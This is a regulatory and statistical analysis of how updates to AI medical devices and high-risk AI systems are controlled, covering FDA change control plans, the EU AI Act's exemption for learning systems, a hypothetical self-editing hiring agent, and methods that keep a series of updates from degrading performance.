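GE HealthCare's MIM Contour ProtégéAI+ has a broader plan. The software outlines organs on scans so that staff planning radiotherapy can direct the beam away from healthy tissue. The FDA cleared the latest version on 27 March 2026, and GE HealthCare (2026) announced in June that the clearance included the plan.

The plan lets the developer, MIM Software, add models for more structures on CT and MR scans and for scans taken on three types of Elekta radiotherapy machine. MIM may also use its existing CT models on scans from those machines after retesting the models, retrain models on better data, and retrain them using a network design the FDA has already cleared. According to the FDA's public summary (2026), the plan names the specific models and structures, which limits what MIM can add.

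Each structure must pass two of three tests. The first is the Dice score, which measures how much the software's outline overlaps with an expert's on a scale from 0 to 1. New structures must score above 0.5, 0.65 or 0.8, depending on their size. The second is the average distance between the two outlines, which must be below 3 mm. In the third, users rate the outline from 1 to 5. The average must be at least 3, which means that minor corrections take less time than drawing the outline from scratch. Each model as a whole must also pass a test of how much correction its outlines need.

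The outline of a structure can therefore fail one test and still reach hospitals. In the version the FDA has just cleared, users rated the outline of the optic chiasm, where the optic nerves cross, only 2.6 on average, but it passed both measurements against the reference software. The rule is easier to defend here than it would be for Fibresolve, because a trained professional can see a bad outline and correct it, while a doctor who reads "Inconclusive" can't tell from that word what the software missed.

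To pass either measurement, a retrained model must also be non-inferior to the most recently released version. The public summary says the company will also compare new or retrained models with the predicate, an earlier cleared version of the software, "when appropriate". However, the non-inferiority tests it lists use the latest release. For structures already included in the marketed software, the minimum Dice score depends on the software's previously published performance. This could serve as a floor, but the summary gives no figures for it.

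People control the release of each update. MIM Software tests it and tells customers when it is available. Customers then read the release notes and decide whether to install it or keep the old version.

### Evidence from use, and automatic updates

The MIM summary describes how the company will test future updates but gives no results from updates made under the plan. The Fibresolve results come only from the comparison on old scans. Neither record shows how an updated device has performed on hospital patients, or whether it has harmed any. Because makers don't publish most of their test results, the public is more likely to hear about successes, and one published success cannot show how often plans block bad updates.

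None of these records describes an authorized device that retrains and updates itself without human action. IMVARIA's staff built and tested version 2 of Fibresolve, and people at MIM Software will do the same for each new model. These two cases therefore don't show how well a plan would control automatic updates.

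## The EU AI Act's exemption for changes fixed in advance

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, has a rule for systems that keep learning by themselves after sale, unlike those of IMVARIA and MIM Software. The Act's strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many AI medical devices as well as software for hiring, lending, policing and other sensitive uses. Before a provider (the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name) puts a high-risk system on the market, the system must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. It needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Changes that the provider fixed in advance can be exempt, much as changes made under an FDA plan don't need a new submission.

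No provider has needed the exemption yet, because the duties for high-risk systems do not start until December 2027. For now, the exemption's short text is almost the only guide to what it means.

### How the conditions combine

Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification. According to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it is a change after release that was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" and that affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or modifies the system's intended purpose. As a formula:

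substantial modification = unplanned change AND (compliance affected OR intended purpose modified)

The requirements concern risk management, data governance, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. An unplanned change needs no new assessment if it affects none of these and does not change the system's purpose.

The exemption in Article 43(4) applies to high-risk systems that "continue to learn after being placed on the market". Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the time of the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Under point 2(f) of Annex IV, the documentation must describe the planned changes in detail and explain the technical means of keeping the system compliant throughout. Point 2(g) also requires test reports, including reports on the planned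 changes, dated and signed by the people responsible. The Act does not explain how to produce a test report on a change that has not yet been made. Presumably the provider tests the updating procedure, for instance by running it on past data, and adds further reports as updates occur.

*Recital 128* of the Act gives the reasoning behind the rule. Recitals explain the purpose of an EU law and guide its interpretation, but they are not binding. This one gives a new operating system or software architecture as an example of a change that may affect compliance and so require a new assessment. It exempts changes in systems that "learn", meaning "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", as long as the provider determined the changes beforehand and the conformity assessment covered them. Without the exemption, a system designed to adapt could legally become a new product each time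 it adapted.

If a planned change is never a substantial modification under Article 3(23), learning systems seem not to need the separate exemption in Article 43(4). That exemption may be there to give their providers certainty, since it specifies what they must write down and when. Or it may be stricter, so that a passing mention in the assessment might be enough for an ordinary planned update but not for a system that updates itself. The text supports either explanation.

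It is also unclear whether the exemption covers a planned change of purpose. Under the formula above, it does. But the grammar of Article 3(23) also allows a reading in which any change of purpose, planned or not, is a substantial modification, and Recital 128 treats a system whose purpose changes as a new system. Article 43(4) mentions only changes to the system and its performance. A cautious provider would include every use it foresees in the intended purpose from the start and have them all assessed.

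The exemption removes only the duty to repeat the assessment. The system must still meet the requirements after every update, so a planned change that makes it discriminate unlawfully is a breach even if the documentation described the change perfectly.

### One hiring system, three changes

The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper by Daniel Schnurr for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a Brussels think tank, uses such a system as a case study. In it, a retailer buys software that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs against a fixed list of skills, and the software has passed its conformity assessment for that purpose. The table adapts three of the paper's examples of changes to the system.

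| Change | Planned in the initial assessment? | Effect | New assessment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software retrains itself every month on the past year's applications | Yes, with limits and tests in the documentation | Rankings shift slightly, within the limits | No |
| The vendor replaces the underlying language model with a newer one | No | Accuracy changes significantly | Probably yes |
| The retailer uses the software to choose staff for promotion, with attendance records and a new video analysis feature | No | The intended purpose changes | Yes |

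The monthly retraining is exempt only while it stays within what the vendor described. If a month of unusual applications pushed the rankings for women past the documented limit, the vendor would not have determined that change in advance. In Schnurr's version, the retailer's personnel department retrains the system from time to time. That makes the exemption harder to claim, because Recital 128 refers to a system that adapts automatically. The vendor might have to rely instead on the general words "foreseen or planned" in Article 3(23).

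The new language model might require a new assessment even if it is an improvement. An unplanned change must "affect" compliance to require one, and the Act does not say whether the effect must be negative. CERRE suggests asking whether the degree of compliance has changed, which would include improvements. If tests showed no relevant difference, the vendor could install the new model without a new assessment, even though nobody had planned the change.

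The use for promotions is the clearest case, because the Act lists recruitment and promotion as separate high-risk uses. Since the retailer made the modification, under Article 25 it replaces the original vendor as the provider of the modified system and must have that system assessed. The vendor must give the retailer the information and technical access it needs. A personnel department could take on a provider's duties without realizing it.

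Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might extend the ranking to all its vacancies, or use the vendor's settings page to alter the scoring weights and lower the cut-off for the shortlist. Either change could affect who gets an interview without requiring new code or data. The classification depends largely on how many changes the vendor's first assessment covered. A broad assessment saves everyone later work, so vendors have a reason to describe as many future changes as they can.

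### Who checks the declared changes

The vendor of the hiring software decides for itself whether its description is good enough. Under Article 43(2), providers assess their own systems in seven of the eight areas on the Act's list of high-risk uses: critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. In the eighth area, biometrics, which includes face recognition, the provider may have to involve a notified body, an outside organization that a member state has authorized to assess products. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven areas without a new law, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

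The provider signs a declaration of conformity, keeps it available to the authorities for ten years and registers the system in an EU database. National authorities can examine the system later, and a provider that breaches its obligations faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The fine is a real deterrent, but no outsider has to read the planned changes before the system goes on the market.

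A device maker in the United States also tests its own updates, but an FDA reviewer has agreed to the tests beforehand. González and colleagues present the American and European schemes as the same process of advance approval. This is about right for medical devices but misleading for hiring software, where nobody outside the company has to approve anything.

The provider of an AI medical device follows the assessment procedure in EU device law, which then also covers the AI Act's requirements. Devices in this group need a notified body, which can therefore examine the planned changes before sale. This is the closest European equivalent of FDA review, but it is spread over many organizations instead of one agency. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which would revise the device rules, counts 51 notified bodies for medical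 devices and 19 for laboratory tests, and reports diverging practices across the EU as a problem. A maker whose plan one body considers too vague may therefore find another more accommodating. Capacity has also been a problem. González and colleagues cite a July 2023 count in which only seven of 35 notified bodies offered an audit within a year.

### A sentence where the FDA has a protocol

The Act's instructions for describing planned changes are a single sentence, point 2(f). Unlike the FDA's guidance, it does not mention acceptance criteria, fresh test data, comparison with the original version, or what to do when an update fails its test. A provider could derive some of these from the Act's general requirements on accuracy and risk management, but it could also present a page of generalities as a detailed description. The brevity is partly deliberate, since technical standards and guidelines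 are supposed to supply the detail, but for now providers have to work out most of it themselves.

González and colleagues point out that neither scheme defines what counts as an improvement or a decline in performance. They want makers to settle this beforehand by choosing the measures, deciding how to weigh them when they conflict, and planning for a version that is better for some patients and worse for others. Setting acceptance criteria for an FDA plan leads makers towards defining these terms. Under the Act, the hiring vendor could describe its monthly retraining without deciding whether better rankings overall justify worse ones for applicants over fifty.

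The Act's exemption is also narrower in that Article 43(4) applies only to systems that continue to learn, while an FDA plan can cover updates that engineers make by hand. Version 2 of Fibresolve would be a poor fit because IMVARIA's staff built it and changed its architecture. Recital 128 cites architecture changes as an example of what can require a new assessment. In Europe, the company would have to argue under Article 3(23) that it had "foreseen or planned" the change.

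### Does an agent that edits its skills continue to learn?

Suppose the retailer's software is an agent that reads applications using skill files, including one on judging foreign qualifications. After recruiters correct several of its rankings, the agent rewrites that file to count vocational certificates more heavily. The rewrite does not change the language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Whether the exemption can cover this edit depends first on whether the agent "continues to learn".

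There is a good case that an agent that rewrites its skill file continues to "learn" under Article 43(4). The agent has automatically adapted how it carries out a function, which is how Recital 128 explains the word. Article 43(4) refers to changes to the system, and the skill file is part of the system even though it is not part of the model. The Act's definition of an AI system says it may show "adaptiveness after deployment" and doesn't mention model weights. The effect on an applicant is also the same whether new weights or a new instruction changed the ranking. CERRE doesn't discuss skill files, but it describes "online learning" as including changes that result from user interactions, and the recruiters' corrections are user interactions.

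The opposing reading starts from the same recital, which refers to changes in "the algorithm and the performance" of systems that learn. The agent's algorithm is arguably unchanged, and the agent is following different written instructions, as it would if a person had edited the file. Elsewhere, the Act connects learning with parameters by defining training data as data used to fit a system's "learnable parameters". On this view, a self-edit is a software update written by the agent. The argument is stronger when the skill is code, because new code can alter the software's architecture.

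The broad reading seems better, because the recital explains learning by what the system does and does not specify a technique. Even on this reading, the recital covers adapting *how* a function is carried out, not adding a function. The revised file on foreign qualifications fits that wording, but a new skill for searching applicants' social media accounts does not, because the agent would be doing something new.

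Even if the agent learns in the Act's sense, the provider faces a bigger obstacle, because it must have determined the changes at the time of the first assessment. It could not have known what the agent would write about vocational certificates, though it could have set boundaries, such as letting the agent reword its criteria but not add a data source, and tested the agent's edits against them. CERRE thinks that performance changes from online learning may qualify if the provider anticipated them and they stay within the limits of the risk assessment, which suggests that boundaries might be enough. But the Act requires "a detailed description of pre-determined changes", and a regulator could reasonably object that a boundary describes only which changes will not happen.

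A provider that loses the argument about learning could still claim under Article 3(23) that it had foreseen the edits, but it would face the same question of how specific its description had to be. It could also argue that an edit was too minor to affect compliance. This argument would probably work for a corrected file path, but not for an edit that changes which applicants reach the shortlist.

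It is also unclear who is responsible when the agent rewrites a skill on the retailer's computers in response to corrections by the retailer's staff. It could be the vendor, which designed the agent to do this, or the retailer, whose staff prompted the change. Article 25 makes whoever substantially modifies a high-risk system its new provider, but the Act contains no rule for modifications a system makes to itself.

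### Two cases from the Centre on Regulation in Europe

CERRE's medical case shows how an update can follow its plan and still cause problems. A hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors, each with its own conformity assessment. One estimates a patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate when it advises on the dose of anaesthetic. A third monitors patients on the ward for signs of deterioration. Its alarm is more sensitive for patients the first system rated high-risk than for the rest, so that nurses are not overwhelmed. The fourth uses the ward system's output to help allocate beds and plan discharges.

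The vendor of the risk estimator then recalibrates it on a larger, more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. A change plan covers the update, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But a given score now represents a somewhat different level of risk, and the anaesthesia and ward systems may be working outside the range of inputs on which their vendors validated them. A patient whose rating falls from high to low would get a less sensitive alarm, even though nobody had changed the alarm itself. The alarm's mistakes could then affect decisions about intensive care beds and discharge.

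The case is hypothetical, and Schnurr does not estimate how often this happens. But the mechanism is plausible, and testing the risk estimator more thoroughly on its own would not reveal the problem. The FDA's plans have a similar gap, because the Impact Assessment covers the maker's own device, and the maker may not know which other companies' products use its output.

In the agentic case, a company gives all its staff a general-purpose AI assistant that nobody has sold or assessed as a high-risk system. If the company built a tool on it to rank job applicants, the company would plainly become the provider of a high-risk system. It is less clear what happens when personnel staff use the assistant to summarize CVs or compare candidates. If the developer then adds planning and the ability to use other software, and the assistant is connected to the company's systems, it might begin to do work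 that counts as high-risk without anyone having chosen to use it for that.

The exemption does not apply here, because it covers only changes fixed at the initial conformity assessment, and this assistant never had that assessment. Under Article 25(1)(c), whoever changes a system's purpose to a high-risk use becomes its provider, which assumes that someone made the change. CERRE considers the provision poorly suited to systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour. An agent that writes its own skills makes the problem worse, because it could respond to a single request by saving a procedure for ranking applicants and use it on every vacancy after that.

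The paper calls for guidance on both cases. It proposes criteria for when a change affects compliance, and lists of changes that do and do not count as substantial. It includes new agent scaffolding (the code around the model that lets it plan and act) and revised system prompts among the changes that may affect compliance, so an agent's edits to its own skills could qualify. It would generally leave routine updates outside the regime, perhaps with a periodic check on whether many small ones add up to a substantial modification.

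CERRE's members include companies as well as regulators, and Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the paper's series. CERRE states that the views are the author's alone. The preference for leaving routine updates alone suits such companies, but the hospital case is an argument for more scrutiny of planned changes.

### The law after the 2026 Omnibus

The Act's high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026 for listed uses such as hiring, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. The law has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. The Omnibus did not change the definition of substantial modification or the exemption for learning systems.

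Systems on the market before those dates come under the high-risk rules only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. A company that launches a hiring agent in 2027 might therefore avoid the rules for years, unless the agent's edits to itself amount to a significant change in its design.

Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* confirms that medical devices remain subject to the full high-risk framework. They are in Section A of Annex I, which lists the products the Act applies to directly. But under a new provision, Article 2(13), the Commission can limit some of the Act's requirements where product law already gives equal or better protection, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify where. The requirements it may limit include technical documentation, where a provider must describe its planned changes. The Commission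 could therefore change how the exemption works for medical devices without amending Article 43(4).

Article 96 requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification but sets no deadline. They were still in preparation in June 2026, according to CERRE, and the Commission does not appear to have published them since. As Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) explain in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, the draft guidelines the Commission issued in May 2026 cover only whether a system is high-risk and leave providers' duties to later documents. The consultation on that draft ran until 23 July, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026).

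Europe may also add change plans to its device law. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed that notified bodies sort changes to a certified device into those the manufacturer can make without notice, those it must report but can make without approval, and those that need approval first. Where appropriate, the notified body and the manufacturer would also agree on a "predetermined change control plan", the FDA's term. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* explains that manufacturers could then make the agreed changes without new approval, and connects the idea with AI devices.

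This plan would be closer to the American one than anything in the AI Act is. An outside body would have to agree to it, and the Commission's summary does not restrict it to systems that learn, so it could cover an update like version 2 of Fibresolve. But the summary does not specify what a plan must contain. The provision would go into an annex of requirements for notified bodies, and in *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025), Baker McKenzie expects a delay while those bodies update their procedures and contracts.

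The proposal would also amend the AI Act's list of regulated products. If it moved medical devices to Section B, as the Omnibus did with machinery, Article 43(4) would no longer apply to them directly. Makers of self-updating devices would then depend on the change plan in device law. The AI Act's exemption would still be available for hiring software and the other listed uses, where providers mostly assess their own compliance.

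## How a series of acceptable updates can add up to harm

Under both the FDA's guidance and the AI Act, a provider mostly has to show that its next update is acceptable. A provider can do this truthfully every time and still end up with a much worse product, because the small losses that each test permits add up, some bad updates pass by luck, and test data become less trustworthy as developers reuse them.

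The intensive-care alarm catches 90% of emergencies at launch, and its non-inferiority margin is 2 percentage points. If each update lowers the true detection rate by 1 point, and the maker compares each version only with the one before it, every update falls within the margin and correctly passes. After ten updates, the alarm catches 80% of emergencies and misses twice as many as it did at launch.

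A larger test set makes this decline more likely, because the test can show more reliably that a small loss is within the margin. With about 1,760 emergencies, the number calculated earlier for this alarm, a version that is 1 point worse has roughly a 27% chance of passing. With four times as many, the chance is about 76%.

Luck causes a different problem. Suppose an update does nothing for the device, and the maker's test for improvement gives such an update a 5% chance of passing. If the maker tests 20 of these worthless updates, each on fresh data, the chance that at least one passes is

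1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

Even with a stricter test that has a 2.5% chance of error for each update, the chance of at least one error in 20 updates is about 40%. A maker that updates its device every month would run 20 tests in less than two years.

### Bio-creep

Drug researchers call this kind of decline bio-creep. It can happen when each new drug only has to be about as good as the last one approved. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied whether it would occur in AI devices under the FDA's 2019 discussion paper, which did not specify how a maker should decide which updates to release. They considered the risk higher for software because a maker can change it quickly and see how earlier versions performed before designing the next.

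Under one scheme, a new version is acceptable if no performance measure falls by more than its margin from the old version and at least one measure improves. A maker can still unintentionally make a device worse through a series of acceptable updates. With a 5-point margin, one update might lose 2.5 points of sensitivity and gain 1.25 points of specificity, and the next might gain 1.25 points of sensitivity and lose 2.5 points of specificity. Each update is acceptable, but together they lower both measures by 1.25 points.

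Feng, Emerson and Simon therefore call an approval bad if the new version is unacceptable relative to *any* version approved before it. They define two error rates over a window of recent periods:

bad approval count = expected number of bad approvals in the window

bad approval ratio = bad approvals ÷ (1 + new benchmarks)

A benchmark is an approved version that has also proved better than the previous benchmark, with no margin allowed. Because the ratio divides by the number of benchmarks, it allows more mistakes when a maker keeps producing real improvements. If it divided by the number of approvals, a maker could inflate that number by alternating between two versions that are each acceptable relative to the other. A companion ratio limits how often the maker wrongly declares a benchmark. The policy controls a version of each ratio that divides the expected number of errors by the expected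 value of the denominator.

The policy that controls the bad approval count works as follows:

1. The maker proposes a new version, which remains a candidate for a limited number of periods.
2. The maker gives the candidate a share of an error budget. The shares of all the tests that count towards the window must not exceed the total.
3. As new patient data arrive, the maker compares the candidate with every approved version, from the oldest to the newest, and stops at the first failure. Because the order is fixed, each comparison can use the candidate's whole share.
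4. If the candidate passes every comparison, including any with versions approved while it was waiting, the maker releases it. Otherwise the maker tries again with more data until the candidate's time runs out. The share covers these repeated attempts.
5. Once the test has dropped out of the window, its share returns to the budget.

The policy for the ratio adds tests for new benchmarks, and each benchmark enlarges the budget for later tests. Feng and colleagues compared both policies with simpler rules in simulations, each run 50 times with 5-point margins.

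| Rule for releasing updates | Slowly worsening proposals: final sensitivity | Proposals that improve, then alternately worsen and improve: final sensitivity | Large improvements: average sensitivity over the series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 68.2% |
| Release everything | Uninformative | 71.1% | 79.0% |
| Compare with the last version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| Compare with the original | 77.9% | 74.9% | 77.9% |
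| Control the bad approval count | 77.8% | 79.9% | 75.3% |
| Control the bad approval ratio | 77.7% | 79.9% | 75.7% |

When the proposals slowly worsened, comparing each version only with the last one lowered both sensitivity and specificity by about 7 points over roughly nine updates. Comparing only with the original prevented that drop, but in the second scenario it lost about 5 points of the gains that the other tested rules kept. The two error-controlling policies did well in both scenarios. They did worse when every proposal was a large improvement, because they took longer to approve good updates. According to the paper's text, the final models differed by 4% in this scenario, but its table shows all the tested rules ending at about 80%, so the disadvantage was mainly delay.

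The FDA's recommendation to compare each version with both the original and the previous one would avoid the worst of these results, but it would still allow a device to lose earlier gains. Suppose the alarm improves from 90% to 96% and then loses a point with each update. After seven updates it is at 89%, still within 2 points of both the original and the previous version. A maker that compared each version with every approved one, as Feng and colleagues propose, would be unlikely to let the alarm fall much below 94%.

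The study assumes that patients and data sources stay the same. In a simulation where changing conditions altered which version was better, a device updated under the policy that controls the bad approval count ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for a device that was never updated. Averaged over the whole series, the gap was only 2.5 percentage points. Feng and colleagues advise makers to check that the ranking of versions is reasonably stable before using either policy. They also found no way to control errors indefinitely without losing many good updates, and suggest that experts review the device thoroughly every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

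### When conditions change

Changing conditions are one of the main reasons to update a device. In *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, the biostatistician Jean Feng (2020) looked for a policy for approving updates under such conditions. Existing methods for changing data guaranteed only that the average error would be close to that of the best sequence of versions in hindsight, which Feng notes "could be arbitrarily poor". If every available version of the alarm misses half the emergencies, a method meets this guarantee by doing nearly as well as the best of them.

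To limit the absolute error, Feng lets the device abstain, which in practice might mean referring the patient to a doctor or ordering another test. Each prediction has a loss, a number that is higher when the prediction is worse, and each abstention has a fixed cost, δ. The aim is to keep the average loss over the whole period, abstentions included, at or below δ + ε, where ε is a margin chosen in advance. The method has four steps:

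1. The maker chooses several approval strategies, ranging from always abstaining to releasing almost every update, and gives them equal weight.
2. In each period, the developers propose a new version. Each strategy divides its weight among the available versions and abstention, and excludes any version whose loss might plausibly exceed δ by more than a set amount.
3. The device combines these choices. It abstains in the resulting share of cases and otherwise gives a weighted average of the versions' predictions.
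4. When the true outcomes come in, the software multiplies each strategy's weight by exp(−λ × its average loss) and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.

The learning rate, λ, determines how quickly the weights respond to losses. With λ at 1.6, the average in Feng's simulations, a strategy with a loss of 0.1 in one period gains 38% in weight relative to one with a loss of 0.3. Since the weights change without human action, the FDA would probably count these updates as continuous learning.

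Feng simulated four patterns over 50 periods, with 75 patients in each. Repeated statistical comparisons with a fixed standard worked well when conditions were stable, but poorly when conditions shifted just after each approval. The new method, which had 12 strategies to choose from, matched or beat the best fixed strategy in all four patterns.

The results on real data were milder. Feng used ten years of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital to predict deaths, retraining the model every quarter on the previous two years. The loss of a model that never changed rose from 0.08 to 0.10. Releasing every update gave the lowest average loss, 0.075, while the new method and repeated statistical tests both averaged about 0.08. Feng considers releasing every update too risky in practice, but these records showed no sign of the harm the tests are meant to prevent. The hospital had shifted the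 dates at random to protect patients' privacy, which may have hidden some changes. On Yelp reviews from 2008 to 2018, the loss of the unchanged model rose from 0.85 to 1.15. Repeated tests did best there, and the new method did almost as well.

The guarantee covers only the average loss over the whole period, so several good months can offset a bad one. It also assumes that there is a known limit on how much conditions can change from one period to the next, and that the monitoring data include the correct outcome for every patient. In the simulations, δ equalled the loss of the first approved model and ε was 60% of δ, so the average loss could be 60% higher than that model's initial loss without breaking the guarantee. The device also abstains at random rather than on the patients who are hardest for it to assess, which a hospital might find difficult to accept.

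### Testing on the same patients again

Both of Feng's approaches need new patient data for testing. Many makers will want to reuse an old test set, as IMVARIA did with Fibresolve, because labelled medical data are expensive. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), most of whom worked at the FDA, simulated how this can go wrong. Their starting model was already as good as possible, so every change made it worse. A developer then tried 50 changes on the same 100 test cases. Each change adjusted the model's use of one irrelevant variable, and whenever a change passed, the developer went further in the same direction.

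When each change was tested on the same patients with an ordinary test at the 10% level, at least one inferior change passed in 75% of the runs. By the end, the model's AUC appeared from the tests to have risen by at least 0.02, but on average it had fallen by 0.025. Some bad changes would also pass by luck on fresh data, but they would have to be lucky again on new patients before the developer could build on them. Reusing the same patients preserves the lucky result, so the developer can mistake it for progress.

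Feng and colleagues propose telling the developer only whether each change passed or failed. This limits what anyone can learn about the test set, but the developer can still use earlier results to choose the next change. Because each pass or fail can lead to a different next change, a sequence of 15 tests has 2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767 possible tests. A simple correction divides the permitted error rate equally among them. With a total error rate of 10%, a change would pass only if an unacceptable change had less than about a 3 in a million chance of producing a result that good, and many good updates would fail.

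A less wasteful method recycles the error budget, so that when a change passes, its share goes to later tests. Accounting for the similarity between successive versions wastes even less of the budget. In the most powerful method, the maker also writes down an exact procedure for generating hypothetical updates before testing begins. The maker never releases these updates or sees their scores, but the software uses the scores to calculate the pass mark. The closer the real updates stay to the hypothetical ones, the easier it is for good updates to pass, so a precise change plan has a statistical advantage as well as a regulatory one.

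In a simulation with 800 test cases and up to 15 tests, the simple correction approved an average of two updates, recycling approved 4.5, and the method with hypothetical updates approved 5.5. The final AUC was 0.80 with hypothetical updates and 0.75 with the simple correction. When the researchers used real intensive-care records to predict episodes of low blood pressure 30 minutes ahead, the order was the same but the differences were smaller.

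Telling developers only whether an update passed or failed makes it hard for them to know what to fix, because they don't see a score, confidence interval or breakdown by type of patient. Someone also has to keep those details from them, but a manufacturer under an FDA plan runs its own tests. IMVARIA has already published detailed subgroup results for the 300 Fibresolve patients, so the developers of a third version would know far more about that test set than a pass or fail result.

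### What the remedies cost

Testing each update on fresh data solves the problem of reuse, but small losses can still add up and bad updates can still pass by luck. It also needs a lot of data. Twenty updates to the intensive-care alarm, each tested on 1,760 new emergencies, would take about 35,000 emergencies.

An error budget limits the chance that a bad update passes by luck, but it requires still more data. If the maker splits a total error rate of 2.5% equally among 20 updates, each test needs about 3,360 emergencies for the same 80% chance of passing an equally good version, or about 67,000 in all. With only four updates, each test needs about 2,500, or 10,000 in all. Limiting the number of updates is therefore one of the easiest protections. However, patients wait longer for improvements, and a device that has begun to fail may stay in use longer. For a decline as slow as the one in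 the Boston records, yearly updates would probably be only slightly worse than quarterly ones.

Comparing updates with a fixed baseline takes relatively little work, though the maker has to keep the old version working and run it on the new test patients, because its score from launch may no longer be a fair reference if the patients have changed. Most devices should probably have at most a few well-tested updates a year, each compared with the original and with the best version so far. A baseline whose performance has declined is a poor guide to safety, so the plan should also set an absolute minimum for performance.

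### Differences over time and between hospitals

A device can satisfy all these tests and still become harder to use well. Hatherley and Sparrow (2023), in *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems*, distinguish diachronic evolution, which is change over time, from synchronic variation, which is difference between copies in use at the same time. Synchronic variation arises when each hospital's copy learns from its own patients. Hatherley and Sparrow think that regulators and researchers have paid too little attention to it.

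They argue first that clinicians have to trust the device enough to heed its alarms, but not so much that they stop checking for themselves. If the device behaves differently after each update and in each hospital, experience with one version is a poor guide to how much to trust another. A patient who returns for another AI-guided treatment, or has it at a different hospital, may face different risks, and the maker may be unable to say what they are. Some copies may also stop improving while others get better, so that the quality of care depends on which hospital a patient uses.

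One reply is that doctors already move between hospitals with different equipment and procedures, and keep learning as tests and treatments change. Hatherley and Sparrow concede this, but answer that a learning device may change faster than clinicians can adapt. Their objection is strong for an alarm that retrains itself every night, but much weaker for a yearly update with release notes, which is closer to what makers now do under change plans.

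Local variation can also be good for patients. A single model for every hospital may suit the largest group of patients and serve the others badly. Hatherley and Sparrow acknowledge this, and cite Futoma and colleagues, who argue that the demand for general rules often trades strong performance at one site for mediocre performance at many. Makers could keep all copies the same through federated learning, in which hospitals train a shared model without pooling their records, but this needs costly computing systems and may make the model less accurate for minority groups. So it would be wrong to treat every difference between hospitals as an injustice, since a hospital whose copy improves does no harm to patients elsewhere.

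The statistical case against local versions is stronger than the ethical one. If forty hospitals each test one worthless local update, and each update has a 5% chance of passing, there is an 87% chance that at least one hospital installs one. Each hospital also has fewer patients for its test, and many would need years to collect 1,760 emergencies. Hatherley and Sparrow conclude that regulators should monitor every copy, but accept that the expense could discourage companies from making such devices.

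### Measuring harm between updates

A more recent proposal moves part of the effort from approving updates to watching what happens afterwards. In *Beyond P-Values*, Chakraborty (2026) argues that a significance test before release reveals little about a device that keeps changing, and recommends tracking three quantities borrowed partly from finance:

- **Calibration error over time** is the average gap between the probabilities a model gives and the true ones. If patients with a predicted risk of 20% fall ill 35% of the time, the model is badly calibrated, even if it still ranks patients in the right order.
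- **Conditional value at risk** is the average harm in the worst cases, such as the worst 5%. It can rise while the overall average hardly moves.
- **Cumulative regret** is the total difference between the harm from the decisions actually taken and the harm from the best decisions in hindsight.

Regret comes closest to measuring the accumulated harm of a series of updates, because it adds up small losses instead of treating each one separately. It is also the hardest measure to calculate. If a patient's cancer spreads after the software advised waiting, nobody can observe what would have happened with earlier treatment.

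Chakraborty illustrates the other two measures with a simulated model over 12 months, as the disease's frequency gradually changes. The AUC stays near 0.83 throughout, while the calibration error rises from 0.02 to 0.12 and the average harm in the worst 5% of cases rises from 0.08 to 0.28. Both cross their safety thresholds by month 6. This is a good reason not to rely on AUC alone, but the toy example does not test whether the measures would detect a series of bad updates. When several measures are checked every month, some will also cross their thresholds by chance, and a hospital that switched off a good alarm after every such false warning would harm patients too. Chakraborty does not estimate how often false warnings would occur.

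## The FDA's 2026 paper on generative and agentic devices

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on devices that use AI to generate content such as text or images. It is neither draft nor final guidance. On the paper's web page, the FDA says it is not proposing a change of policy or telling companies what evidence to submit. The agency also leaves open whether it has the legal power to do what it discusses. The 30-page paper includes 26 questions for the public, who had until 19 October to respond.

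The FDA's earlier policy dealt mainly with models that engineers retrain. The agency now recognizes that a generative device can also change through its prompts, retrieval, guardrails, orchestration or user interface, according to the law firm Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). Suppose a company sells a conversational assistant that advises diabetes patients on their insulin dose. The company could change that advice without changing the model. It could rewrite the prompt, which gives the model its standing instructions, or change the retrieval, which determines what medical documents the software looks up before it answers. It could also loosen a guardrail that blocks doses above a limit, or alter the orchestration, the code that decides which steps run and in what order. An agent's skills serve as prompts and orchestration, so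 rewriting a skill changes the device in a way the FDA has begun to consider.

Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* points out that the FDA's paper omits the agency's 2019 distinction between locked and adaptive algorithms. The distinction would fit these devices poorly. A generative model may give different answers to the same question, so it doesn't meet the FDA's old definition of "locked" even if nobody has changed it and it has learned nothing.

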